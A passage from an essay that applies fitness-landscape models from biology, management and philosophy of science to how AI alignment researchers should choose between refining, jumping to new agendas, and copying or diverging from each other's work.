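Their figure of 50 changes, at the lowest interdependence, probably reflects a different limit, the number of places a jump can land. When each choice has only two options, a jump that changes all 100 can land in only one place. The number of possible landing places is greatest when a jump changes about half of the choices.

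### Do rugged landscapes call for longer jumps?

A searcher who makes only single changes gets stuck sooner on a more rugged landscape, and so needs to try something else sooner. This partly supports the common assumption that the more rugged a landscape is, the further a searcher should jump. *Rugged landscapes*, an article about putting better practices into use, gives an example with ten choices. Repeated small improvements work well alone when K is low, but as K rises, a mixture of small improvements and ready-made interventions works best.

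The jumps don't necessarily need to be longer, because correlation fades quickly on a rugged landscape and a searcher doesn't have to go far to find something very different. The next table applies the shortcut to the three neighbour correlations that Kauffman and colleagues used in their own calculations.

| Correlation between neighbours | Best distance at z = 0.5 | Best distance at z = 1 | Best distance at z = 2 |
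|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the best distance is below 1, even a single change goes further than ideal, so the searcher should consider only options one change away. Kauffman and colleagues also found that the best distance shrank as correlation fell. With no correlation, every distance offers the same prospects, so if each change takes effort, the searcher should make only one.

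These results assume that the searcher hasn't already tried the neighbours. On a local peak, all the neighbours are worse, so the next trial has to change at least two things. Even then, there is reason to try two or three changes before trying twenty. For a searcher two standard deviations above average, with neighbours correlating at 0.9, the expected improvement is 0.09 from two changes and 0.04 from ten. On a peak, the figure for two changes would be somewhat lower, because each failed neighbour is also evidence against the approaches just beyond it.

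Even if alignment research is stuck, it may not need a completely different approach. For example, a team that has run out of ways to improve a monitor of a model's outputs could change the monitor and the training method together and keep everything else. That may be enough to get off the local peak without giving up most of what the team knows.

### Why long jumps become less productive

Someone who makes only long jumps is in effect drawing approaches at random. The chance that the second draw beats the first is 1/2, the chance that the third is the best so far is 1/3, and the chance for draw number n is 1/n. Adding these up, and counting the first draw, gives the expected number of records after n draws:

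1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.58

Ten draws yield about three records on average, 100 yield about five, and 1,000 yield seven or eight. Each tenfold increase in draws adds only about 2.3 more. If heights follow a bell curve, the best of ten draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

Kauffman and Levin reached a similar result with the halving argument they used for uphill climbs. On average, each improvement halves the share of approaches that are still better, so the wait for the next one doubles. This gives about log2(1,000), or ten, improvements after 1,000 trials. They say their method should slightly overestimate the number of improvements, and point to the mathematical theory of records, the source of the logarithmic formula. The overestimate arises because an unusually lucky draw lands very near the top,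 which makes the wait for the next improvement extremely long.

One test of the doubling rule used the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With random rearrangements of a 100-city route, each doubling of the number of trials added about 0.8 improvements, between the 1 predicted by the doubling rule and the 0.69 predicted by record theory. The doubling rule closely fitted the results of gene network simulations. Under either prediction, long jumps produce quick successes followed by long periods without any.

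Refinement does much better where neighbours resemble each other. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with N = 96 and K = 8, an uphill walk took about 28 steps and reached a height of 0.68. A climber who never tries the same neighbour twice from one position would need fewer than 2,800 trials to get there. The best of 2,800 random draws on such a landscape would reach only about 0.60. On the fully random landscape, where single changes are no more informative than long jumps, uphill walks reached only 0.58.

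Kauffman and Levin also compared jump lengths on their travelling salesman routes by swapping the positions of cities, making one, two, three or four changes at a time. Single changes improved the routes quickly at first but stopped helping after about 60 improvements. Two or three changes at a time kept producing improvements after that. Four produced them more slowly than three, and long jumps were slower still. Kauffman and Levin attribute this to the longer jumps ignoring the information gained by finding a good hill. This is probably the best evidence in these studies for moderately distant search, although it comes from a single type of problem.

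Long jumps also work less well as the system being improved gets more complex. Kauffman and Levin tried to evolve gene networks towards a target pattern by changing half of their connections at a time. A network's score was the share of genes that matched the target, and an average network scored about 0.5. After 100 generations, networks with 20 genes had reached 0.88, those with 50 genes 0.77, and those with 100 genes 0.67. In a large system, very few random combinations are much better than average in most respects at once. If an alignment approach involves many choices, a random long jump would be a poor way to find a good approach.

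Researchers use theory, analogies and results from other fields to choose new agendas, so their jumps should succeed more often than random draws. But the calculation suggests that the thousandth idea for a completely new agenda is unlikely to be the best so far unless people have become better at generating ideas.

Kauffman and Levin expected searches that mix small and large changes to go through three phases. Long jumps dominate early, when the starting point is poor and large improvements are easy to find. Local climbing then takes over because it produces improvements more often. When the climb ends, the searcher has to wait for a jump that lands on the side of another hill.

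### Starting points and tightly coupled agendas

Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, used a landscape model to study how organisations change. When the landscape has several peaks, an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting point influences which peak it finds. Two alignment agendas could therefore remain different for years because their founders started from different methods, even if both have made sensible improvements ever since.

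Levinthal also looked at what happens when the environment changes. Tightly coupled organisations, whose parts depend strongly on each other, often failed, and their survival was associated with successful "reorientation". There was no such association for loosely coupled organisations, which could adapt well enough through small changes.

In alignment, the most important change in the environment would be a new kind of AI system. Suppose an agenda combines a particular model design, a tool for reading that design's internals, and a training method that depends on the tool. If developers abandon the design, all three parts might have to change together. An agenda whose parts were more independent could replace one and keep the others. So interdependence is a reason to prepare for larger changes when AI systems change, even though it shortens the best search distance on a fixed landscape.

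Levinthal's result is about successful reorientations, so an organisation can't use it to predict how an attempt will turn out. It therefore doesn't justify reorganising every tightly coupled agenda whenever a new model appears.

### Widening a search in steps

A team can also take a middle course between refining one part of an approach and redesigning the whole thing. It can start with some of the choices, ignore how changing them affects the rest, and bring in the remaining choices later. Baumann and Siggelkow, in *Dealing with Complexity*, compared this stepwise search with one that considered the whole system from the start.

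One example is Team New Zealand's design of a yacht for the America's Cup. The team first concentrated on the hull, trying only simple variations of the keel and ignoring the mast and sails. Once it had a robust hull design, it turned to the neglected parts.

In the main simulation, a system had eight choices, and each depended on all the others. A team searching the whole system changed one choice at a time and kept the change if overall performance improved. A stepwise team began with one choice and judged changes only by that choice's own contribution. When it could find no more improvements, it added a second choice, and so on until it was considering all eight. Across 10,000 landscapes, the stepwise teams finished at 0.876 of the best possible performance and the whole-system teams at 0.860.

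Stepwise search worked better because the teams initially accepted some changes that made the whole system worse, which took them off low peaks where a whole-system search would have stopped. They also looked at more designs, 51 on average compared with 13. The gain in final height was small, equivalent to closing about 11 per cent of the remaining gap to the best design, and it took almost four times as many trials.

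The advantage depended on three conditions:

- The teams searched mainly by small changes. Teams that could change two or three choices at once gained less from widening in steps.
- They judged changes narrowly at first, but eventually judged them by the performance of the whole system. Teams that always looked at one part at a time did worse than whole-system teams.
- The choices depended on each other. With K = 0, every team found the best design.

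The first step could be large. Starting with five choices and then adding three one by one gave 0.875, almost the same as adding every choice separately. Starting with one choice, adding two more one by one and then adding the remaining five together gave 0.864, not much above the whole-system teams. Baumann and Siggelkow also found that a team should begin with the choices that affect many others and end with those that many others affect.

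An alignment agenda might do well to start with the training method, because it affects how well almost every other safety measure works. The final monitoring system should probably come late, since its value depends on what the model can do and how developers trained it. A group could spend its first year finding a training method that makes a model's internals easier to read, even if the result is temporarily less safe overall than a standard model with good filters. The group would need to do this in a laboratory rather than in a product people use, and assess the model with filters again before drawing conclusions.

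Time pressure reversed the result. When teams had only a few periods, each long enough to assess one alternative, searching the whole system was best. With at least 18 periods, it was better to leave one choice until later, and with at least 26, it was better still to leave two. With less time, a stepwise team could reach the deadline before correcting changes that harmed the whole system.

### Comparing a new agenda with an old one

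The model of Kauffman and colleagues scores a trial only by the height at which it lands. But in research, a new agenda usually begins as a rough idea that people can improve. A jump lands on a slope, and the height of that point is a poor guide to the height of the peak above it. Comparing a refined agenda with an undeveloped one therefore confuses the quality of each approach with the amount of work people have put into it.

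The three-choice example from earlier shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the field is stuck at 110, which combines written principles, internal checks and tests and has a height of 0.65. Four approaches are at least two changes away. This table gives the height of each one at first and after repeatedly making the best single change.

| Landing point | Height on landing | Height after climbing |
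|---|---|---|
| 011 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 000 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 001 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Only one of the four jumps is an improvement on landing, but two are after climbing. Approach 001 has the lowest height of the eight, yet it is one change away from the best. A funder who compared it with the established approach right after the jump would see a height of 0.30 against 0.65 and might reasonably cancel it.

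The other two jumps lead back to where the field started. Even on a large landscape with many peaks, a jump with time to climb may not reach a higher peak. If the current peak is typical and the new climb starts far enough away to be independent, the new peak has about an even chance of being higher. If the current agenda is the best of nine independent climbs, a tenth has only a one-in-ten chance of beating it. The calculation is the same as for records among random draws, but each draw now takes much more effort because it includes developing an agenda.

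Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated what happens when organisations must compete before they have finished improving. Each simulation placed 200 organisations on a landscape with 20 choices, split into two related problems of ten choices each. The organisations used one of four search strategies. All four strategies eventually reached the same average height, about 0.69, but in different ways.

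Performance partway through only weakly predicted the final result. The correlation between performance in period 15 and performance in period 100 was 0.52 for organisations that looked at the whole problem and tested changes before adopting them, and 0.27 for those that worked on one problem first and began the second only after period 30. Starting the second problem made their early work partly obsolete, because the two problems affected each other.

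Levinthal and Posen then removed about 95 per cent of the organisations over the 100 periods, with weaker performers more likely to go. Depending on the strategy, between 65 and 77 per cent of the survivors wouldn't have been among the best if all the organisations had continued. Choosing survivors at random would have been wrong about 95 per cent of the time, so current performance was informative but far from reliable.

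For alignment, a fairer comparison would look at agendas after similar amounts of work, or at how quickly each is improving. A funder could use old records for the first comparison, for example by comparing a two-year-old interpretability method with what an established training method had achieved after its first two years. This is still imperfect, because newer agendas benefit from better models and tools. It also leaves open how long a new agenda should have before lack of progress counts against it.

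### How deadlines change the choice

Suppose a team monitors the written reasoning of AI models for signs of trouble and is considering a move to systems with mathematical guarantees. The numbers here are invented. The monitoring approach has a height of 0.60, and each year of refinement closes half the remaining gap to a local peak at 0.68.

If the team moves, it spends the first year learning new methods and reaches a height of only 0.40. There is a 40 per cent chance that the new approach leads to a peak at 0.90, in which case each further year closes a third of the gap. Otherwise it never beats the old approach. The team can always return to monitoring at 0.60, so the table counts the better approach at the deadline.

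| Years until the deadline | Expected height from refining | Expected height from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

With a two-year deadline, the team should refine its monitoring. If it switches to guarantees, they will have reached only 0.57 by then even if they are the right approach, and the team will have to use the monitoring system it stopped improving. With a ten-year deadline, refinement adds almost nothing after the first few years, and switching is better on average despite a 60 per cent chance of failure.

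A long deadline also lets the team change its mind. If it can tell after three years that the guarantees won't work, it can return to monitoring and still get close to 0.68. The expected height from moving then rises from 0.71 to 0.76.

In practice, nobody knows the deadline. Suppose it is either two or ten years away, and the team could return to monitoring if it is ten. Refining is then better than moving only if the chance of the two-year deadline is above about 58 per cent. People who agree completely about the two approaches could therefore choose differently because they disagree about when dangerous AI systems will arrive. Similarly, in Kauffman and colleagues' model, giving less weight to future gains reduces the best search distance.

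This argument assumes that every increase in height is worth something. If an approach has to reach some minimum height before it prevents a catastrophe, refinement might have no chance of succeeding. Suppose the minimum in the example is 0.75. Monitoring never reaches it, while the guarantees have a 40 per cent chance of reaching it within four years but no chance within two.

Having a minimum to reach also changes the best distance for a single trial. Under the bell-curve formulas, the chance of exceeding a target height T above the current height z is greatest when r = z/T. If the current position is two standard deviations above average, the target is three, and neighbours correlate at 0.9, the best distance is about 3.8 changes instead of 1.1. The chance of success at that distance is about 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a single change. So a team that has time for only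 one more attempt, and is confident that its current approach isn't enough, may have good reason to make a larger change than it otherwise would.

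## Should researchers spread out or copy the best result so far?

The firm in Kauffman and colleagues' model searches alone, but alignment researchers can read each other's papers. Someone whose approach has stalled can copy the best published one or look for something nobody else has tried. The best choice for that person may be bad for the field, because if everyone copies the same result, the field will refine one approach and learn little about the others. Without any copying, though, people will keep repeating work that others have already done.

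Several groups have simulated this problem. Their answers depend heavily on what the simulated researchers copy and how often they do it.

### A landscape with two hills

Philosophers of science had already modelled how scientists choose between projects. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, had them explore a landscape instead. Their landscape is a square grid of 10,201 approaches to one research topic. Most of it is a flat plain where every approach is worthless, but two smooth hills rise from it. Height represents the significance of what a scientist would learn by using an approach. The scientists start at random places on the plain and follow one of three rules:

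- Lone searchers, which Weisberg and Muldoon call controls, ignore everyone else. They keep going while a direction leads uphill, turn back when it leads downhill, and occasionally change direction on flat ground.
- Followers look at the eight adjacent approaches and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is better than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited one.
- Mavericks move to adjacent approaches that nobody has visited, and turn back if they lose height.

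Mavericks did far better than the others. A group of 400 mavericks visited 90 per cent of the approaches on the hills in 200 steps, while 400 followers visited only 17 per cent in 1,000 steps. Mavericks also seemed to help followers. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share visited from 7 to 15 per cent, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17 to 28 per cent. Because the gain was bigger in the larger group, Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks were helping stuck followers move again as well as making discoveries themselves.

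On these numbers, a community should consist entirely of mavericks. But Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a few mavericks among many followers, because original work probably takes more resources. Research uses no resources in their model, so this recommendation rests on an extra assumption rather than on the simulations.

### Two coding errors

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, checked the program and found that two of the three rules didn't work as described. The program let followers move to a visited approach that was equally good, when it should have required a better one. Every approach on the plain is equally good, so a follower would take one step, go back to the approach it had just left because that was the only visited one nearby, and repeat these two moves forever. A similar mistake made lone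 searchers stand still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground.

The table compares the original results for groups of ten with Alexander and colleagues' results after they corrected the rules.

| Rule | Original: runs that found both peaks | Original: average steps | Corrected: runs that found both peaks | Corrected: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone searchers | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
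| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks' results also got worse, although their rule had no error. This may be because Alexander and colleagues started the scientists in small clusters instead of scattering them singly. In groups of 100 on this landscape, lone searchers, who paid no attention to anyone else, visited 67 per cent of the hills within 200 steps, compared with 37 per cent for mavericks and 23 per cent for followers.

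The mavericks' apparent help to followers disappeared too. Working followers in a group of 100 visited 23 per cent of the hills on their own and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks still added their own discoveries, but these fell from 19 per cent of the hills alongside 100 followers to 12 per cent alongside 400, because more followers left them less to find.

Alexander and colleagues also tried a rule based on flocks of birds, in which scientists steer away from anyone who gets too close and occasionally guess the way to the top of a hill. A hundred of these scientists typically found both peaks in 37 steps, faster than mavericks did, even though all hundred followed the same rule.

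"Division of labour" can mean that members of a community work on different projects, or that they choose projects in different ways, some cautiously and some adventurously. Alexander and colleagues' criticism applies to the claim that a community needs both cautious and adventurous members. A field might still benefit from spreading its members across many projects, and it could do so even if they all chose projects in the same way.

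Seeking novelty also works less well when researchers make mistakes. Alexander and colleagues point out that a maverick avoids any approach somebody has already tried, so if the first person to try a good approach wrongly reports that it is poor, mavericks may take a very long time to find it. This could easily happen in alignment, where a promising idea may fail its first test because the model was too weak or the test was badly designed.

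### Copying one change or a whole approach

A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to search, so Alexander and colleagues repeated the comparison on NK landscapes with 8 to 96 choices. Each simulated scientist tried one change at a time and kept it if it helped. In the version with copying, whenever a change helped one scientist, all the others made the same change.

Copying had little effect. With 96 choices and K = 8, the average height after 1,000 steps was 0.68 without copying and 0.70 with it. Alexander and colleagues say that copying made no difference on landscapes of this kind. That is slightly too strong, because with 100 simulations for each setting, a gap of 0.02 is probably too large to be chance. But the largest gain from copying for any combination of N and K was only 0.03.

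The reason is that a change that helps one approach may harm another. In the three-choice example, switching from tests to proofs helps a researcher who combines human ratings with internal checks. The same switch would lower the score of a colleague at 110, who uses written principles, from 0.65 to 0.50. The colleague would have to copy the whole approach, including the human ratings, to reach 0.80.

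Alexander and colleagues then used a smoother landscape, where a choice is worth more if the choices around it have the same setting. With K = 8, copying cut the average number of steps the scientists took from nearly 1,000 to about 250. Whether copying single improvements helps therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers usually don't know. This suggests that alignment researchers should be careful when borrowing a technique that worked as part of somebody else's approach.

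### When explorers and extractors help each other

A mixture of strategies can still be best in a different model. In a 2013 draft of *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, Thoma argued that Weisberg and Muldoon's followers were unrealistic because they spent much of their time repeating others' work, which brings scientists neither knowledge nor credit. Thoma replaced them with extractors, who try new approaches as close as possible to the best ones nearby. Explorers also avoid repeating work, but they try approaches as far as possible from what others have done.

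Thoma put 40 scientists on a landscape with two hills and varied how far they could see and move in one step. The table gives the share of the total significance they had discovered after 150 rounds.

| How far scientists can see and move | All extractors | Mixed group | All explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent approaches only | 30% | 60% (half explorers) | 67% |
| Up to 10 squares away | 85% | 93% (40% explorers) | 58% |

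With only adjacent moves, explorers did best alone. In mixed groups, extractors often couldn't cross the trails of visited approaches that explorers left behind, so few reached the best parts of the hills early on. Thoma suspects that this happens because the map is two-dimensional, and that a landscape with more dimensions would offer more ways around a trail. With longer moves, the two groups worked together. Explorers found the hills, and extractors then worked through the good approaches nearby while the explorers moved on.

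Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, states more generally that a division of labour helps only if scientists are flexible enough to change topics and know enough about work that differs from their own. This seems plausible for alignment, where someone who finds a promising theory can't rely on colleagues to develop it if they don't understand it or would need years to learn the mathematics.

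But scientists can also be too flexible. In the 2013 draft, Thoma also let them see the whole landscape and move anywhere on it. Mixed groups still did best, but every group did much worse than with a range of 10. After 300 rounds, the best mixture had found 79 per cent of the total significance, compared with nearly all of it at the shorter range. The extractors all rushed to the best result so far and left the other hill half explored.

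At a range of 10, explorers also made less valuable discoveries per move than extractors. Scientists who care only about their own discoveries would therefore rather be extractors, and the field would end up with too few explorers. Thoma suggests that the extra prestige scientists get for novel work may help correct this.

### Why copying the best can be worse

On Thoma's landscape, agents had to discover almost everything for themselves. In a 2007 simulation, David Lazer and Allan Friedman instead let agents on an NK landscape copy complete solutions from their contacts. An agent copied the best solution it could see, and if its own was already the best, it tried a small change. Lazer and Friedman compared a network where every agent could see all the others with one where each could see only a few neighbours. The well-connected group improved faster, but the sparsely connected one reached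 better solutions in the long run because it tried more alternatives before settling on one.

Philosophers call this transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for a community to find the good approaches before it settles on one. A community that never settled would not benefit much from its variety.

Changing the rule for whom agents copy can also produce transient diversity, without slowing down communication. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) compares a community that uses Lazer and Friedman's rule with one in which agents copy a randomly chosen contact whose solution is better than their own, though not necessarily the best. Each community had 100 agents, and the landscapes had 20 choices, which gives just over a million possible approaches. Wu varied both K and the density of the network, as well as how often agents copied, which ranged from every round to every fifth round.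 Agents tried small changes in the rounds when they didn't copy. Wu ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

Communities that always copied the best result were ahead at first, but those that copied any better result usually finished higher. This happened in every setting where agents copied at most every second round, and in over 74 per cent of all settings. The advantage was greatest in dense networks, where copying the best result made the whole community settle very early.

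In the three-choice example, suppose three researchers start at 000 (height 0.40), 010 (0.45) and 100 (0.55), and can all see each other's results. If they copy the best result, the first two move to 100. From there, the only improvement is 110, so the group ends at 0.65.

If researchers copy any approach better than their own, the one at 010 still moves to 100, the only better option. But the one at 000 has two better options and half the time chooses 010, passing over 100, the best one available. From 010, trying small changes at random is equally likely to lead to 011 or 110. The group therefore has a one-in-four chance of finding the best approach, which has a height of 0.80, as long as the researcher has time to find it before copying again. The average result rises from 0.65 to 0.69.

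The condition about time matters because Wu found that when agents copied every round, copying anything better could do worse than copying the best. Suppose approach C is slightly better than B, and the best peak is near C. A community that copies the best goes to C and finds that peak. A community that copies anything better splits between B and C, and if the group at B finds a lower peak first, the others may join it before they finish exploring around C. With longer gaps between copying, both groups have time to finish exploring.

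Agents who copy the best can also take advantage of those who don't. Wu found that in mixed communities, the agents who copied the best scored higher early on and still shared the good solutions that the others eventually found. Mixed communities ended with higher scores than those in which everyone copied the best, but lower scores than those in which nobody did. A student who chooses the most successful alignment agenda may therefore be making a sensible career decision, even if the field would benefit if more students chose the second or third.

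Wu's rule has limits as a guide to research. It preserves decent approaches, but an agent with a very poor one will usually abandon it at the first chance to copy, even if a great approach is only one change away. The rule also assumes that everyone can tell which of two approaches is better, which is often the hardest question in alignment.

### Experiments with people

Experiments haven't settled whether well-connected groups do worse. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments, each with 16 people solving a problem together. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports that these groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, the opposite of Lazer and Friedman's result.

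*Impact of network structure on collective learning* found support for Lazer and Friedman in a data science competition. Participants tried to improve statistical models and could adopt better solutions from their contacts. In all 16 trials, both the best and the average solutions were better in networks that spread information slowly than in networks that spread it quickly. This task is closer to real research than a search for points on a map, though it still had an objective score that everyone could see.

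The two sets of experiments used different kinds of problem. Mason and Watts's landscape had two dimensions, whereas Lazer and Friedman's had 20 interdependent choices. People may also copy in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks and found that either result can occur, depending on the copying rule. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, fast networks do better when people copy the solution that most of their contacts use, and slow networks do better when people copy the most successful person.

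This makes it hard to say whether alignment researchers communicate too much. A new researcher may join an agenda because it has the best results or because most of their friends work on it. Both look like copying, but in these simulations they work best in different kinds of network.

Researchers can also collaborate. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents that sometimes work together and find solutions that neither could have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than agents working independently. Networks that spread information slowly were better when agents mostly copied, but connecting everyone to everyone else was best when they mostly collaborated.

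Resolution wants theorists from several fields in one organisation so that they exchange ideas more often. In Wu's model, long gaps between exchanges help because they give people time to develop their own approaches. But if Resolution's staff mainly combine knowledge that no single person has, the collaboration model supports putting them together. The organisation could get some of both benefits if its research directors shared methods and criticism freely but didn't all switch to whichever project looked best at the time.

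In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem and varied who could communicate with whom. In tightly clustered networks, where people's contacts could also communicate with each other, participants gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories about what it meant. A close group of alignment researchers might similarly be good at testing a model in many ways but still interpret all the results the same way.

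People in experiments also face the conflict between personal and group success that Wu found in simulations. Mason described a game in which players earned points by searching a hidden landscape and could copy three other players. Copying known solutions helped individuals, but the group did better when people explored.

### Teams from different disciplines

In the models so far, each researcher has had a complete approach, but in many projects each person works on only part of one. *The division of cognitive labor and the structure of interdisciplinary problems* (Reijula, Kuorikoski and MacLeod, 2023) models teams from different disciplines that each control some of the choices. Its main example has 12 choices in two blocks of six. Choices within a block depend on each other, but the blocks are independent.

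A team searching all 12 choices together has 2^12, or 4,096, combinations to consider, while two teams that take one block of six each have 64 per team, or 128 in total. In the simulations, this division gave the best balance of speed and quality. Treating every choice as a separate problem produced the fastest progress at first, but the search soon got stuck. Searching all 12 choices together eventually found the best solution, but much more slowly.

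Finding the right division may be difficult. Teams that split the problem into five and seven choices did only slightly worse than teams with the correct split, so they might not notice their mistake. Teams that split it into one and eleven did worse than both teams that treated every choice separately and teams that didn't divide the problem at all. Academic disciplines developed for reasons that have little to do with alignment, so a division between, say, computer scientists and economists may not match the structure of the problem.

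When the blocks depend on each other, teams may have to take turns. Reijula and colleagues give an example with two teams that each have two choices. The first team can make one improvement, but its next change helps only after the second team has made one, and the second team then has to wait for the first. If the teams worked separately and combined their results at the end, they could miss the solution. An interpretability team and a training team might be in this position if the first needs a more readable model to improve its tools, and the second needs better tools to make the model more readable.

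Deadlines make this kind of cooperation harder. Interdisciplinary grants typically last three to six years, and researchers know they will probably return to their own disciplines afterwards. Reijula and colleagues argue that this makes it sensible for researchers to divide the problem along familiar lines and use established methods, which bring publishable results sooner. Grants intended to encourage new combinations of methods could therefore make researchers more conservative in the methods they choose. The simulations support the claim about speed, but they don't model how researchers choose their methods, so the rest of the argument is a hypothesis about incentives.

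They suggest longer projects or permanent positions, and judging results only after several disciplines have worked on them together. Joint evaluation prevents a team from rejecting a change that looks bad on its own but would help once another team had adapted to it. It doesn't make the search faster, because the teams are in effect searching a larger space.

Reijula and colleagues also accept that a quick, imperfect solution may be better when a problem is urgent, so people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years could reasonably prefer established methods. But it would be a mistake to fund a three-year interdisciplinary project in the hope of a new method and then judge it by how many results it produces in the first year.

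### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, has argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team with four times as many skilled people would finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares thinks talented newcomers tend to start their own directions instead of speeding up existing ones.

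One reply is that newcomers should start their own directions, because most possible directions are untested and the field needs more people to search them. The two views are compatible. Suppose an approach takes one researcher ten years to develop, and nobody can speed up the work. Four researchers on four separate approaches will still need ten years, but if the quality of the results follows a bell curve, the best of the four will be about one standard deviation better than average.

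Soares's argument therefore matters most if time is short. It assumes that progress on one approach does little to help people working on another, as in Alexander and colleagues' rugged landscapes, where copying single improvements hardly helped. The reply assumes that good approaches are still undiscovered and that somebody will develop them once they are found. In Thoma's simulations with longer moves, groups of only explorers did much worse than mixed groups, because they moved on before working through what they had found.

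Additional searchers save some time in these models, but far less than Soares's definition of stacking would require. In Alexander and colleagues' corrected simulations, 200 lone searchers found both peaks in 33 steps on average, about three times as fast as ten did. With more searchers, someone comes across a hill sooner, but each searcher still has to climb it one step at a time.

Soares's observation is also mainly about people capable of leading a new direction. Most alignment researchers aren't in that position, and iterative alignment has far more of them than any other agenda. The field could have too many people refining one family of methods while a few leaders are too scattered to help each other.

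John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reportedly sees it as a good sign when people working independently arrive at the same ideas. This assumes that good ideas can be reached from more starting points than bad ones, which isn't always true on a rugged landscape. In the three-choice example, half of the starting points lead to the lower peak if researchers always make the best single change. Two researchers who start at random points will therefore agree half the time, and when they agree, they are as likely to be on the lower peak as on the higher one.

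Agreement means even less if people have copied each other. Communities in Wu's simulations settle on a shared solution whether it is good or bad. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and may soon get suggestions from the same AI tools, so it can be hard to tell whether two of them reached an idea independently. Even those who have never read each other's work might make the same mistake if they judge progress with the same flawed test. Agreement would be more convincing between people who used different tests and could explain why they rejected the alternatives.

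## Can the ruggedness of alignment research be estimated?

Much of the advice from landscape models, such as when to copy a colleague's improvement and how much a new approach should differ from the current one, depends on how rugged the landscape is. Alignment researchers who disagree about strategy may therefore disagree partly about ruggedness, which someone could measure.

No one seems to have measured the ruggedness of alignment research. But biologists and computer scientists have standard methods for measuring ruggedness, and management researchers have tried to estimate something similar for patented inventions.

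### Four measures and the data they need

| Measure | What it describes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour correlation | How well the height of one approach predicts heights one change away | Heights of many pairs of neighbours from all over the landscape |
| Correlation length | The distance at which that predictive power has mostly gone | The neighbour correlation or, better, correlations at several distances |
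| Density of local peaks | The share of approaches that no single change improves | The height of each sampled approach and of all its neighbours |
| Height–distance correlation | Whether approaches get better as they get closer to the best one | Heights of many approaches, and knowledge of which one is best |

Investigators usually measure the neighbour correlation with a random walk. They start at a random approach, make one random change after another whether or not it helps, and then check how well each height predicts the next. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) credits the method to Weinberger, Kauffman's co-author on the NK model. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) describes a program that runs about 1,000 walks, commonly with as many steps in each as there are choices. With ten choices,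 that makes 10,000 steps on a landscape of 1,024 approaches. A computer can easily take that many steps if it can look up the heights, but the method is impractical if every step requires training a model.

A random walk represents the whole landscape only if the landscape has similar statistics everywhere, a condition that *Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes* (2012) states. Alignment research may well not meet this condition. Variations on a training method could form a fairly smooth region while combinations of proofs and model designs form a rugged one, and a walk through the smooth region would reveal little about the rugged one.

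Researchers also use the labels "smooth" and "rugged" differently. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020), about designing neural networks by simulated evolution, counts a landscape as smooth if the correlation is above 0.15. In an NK landscape with ten choices, a neighbour correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a K of 7.5 out of a maximum of 9, which most users of the NK model would call very rugged.

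Counting local peaks takes more data, because the investigator has to check every neighbour of each approach. An easier method is to run many uphill climbs and record their lengths, since short climbs suggest many peaks. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) reports that real software systems with many settings had large numbers of local peaks, and that performance was only weakly correlated even between configurations that differed in one setting. An alignment method is also a set of options that engineers can switch, so these results are some reason to take ruggedness seriously, though they don't show that alignment methods behave the same way.

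The height–distance correlation is the most directly useful of the four, and the easiest to get wrong. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) describes three classes of problem proposed by computer scientists Jones and Forrest. If the correlation is −0.15 or lower, the problem is straightforward, because approaches tend to improve as they get closer to the best one. Between −0.15 and 0.15, the problem is difficult. At 0.15 or above, it is misleading, because approaches tend to improve as they get further from the best one.

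However, this method requires somebody to know the best approach already. Suppose researchers in the three-choice example have tried everything except 011, the true best, and believe that 110 is the best possible. If they measure distances from 110, the correlation across their seven approaches is −0.95, and the landscape seems to be an almost perfect slope towards the approach they already have. If they measured distances from 011 instead, the correlation across the same seven approaches would be +0.39, in the misleading class. Alignment researchers, too, can measure distances only from the best approach they know, so a strong correlation would be weak evidence that nothing better exists.

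### Why K alone isn't enough

Many users of the NK model treat K, or K divided by N, as a measure of how hard a problem is. Vuculescu and colleagues argue that this misses at least two features of real problems. A landscape can be deceptive, meaning that most of its slopes lead to a peak that isn't the highest. It can also be neutral, meaning that many neighbouring approaches are equally good. A searcher who seems stuck on a neutral landscape may be able to move between these approaches until they find an improvement.

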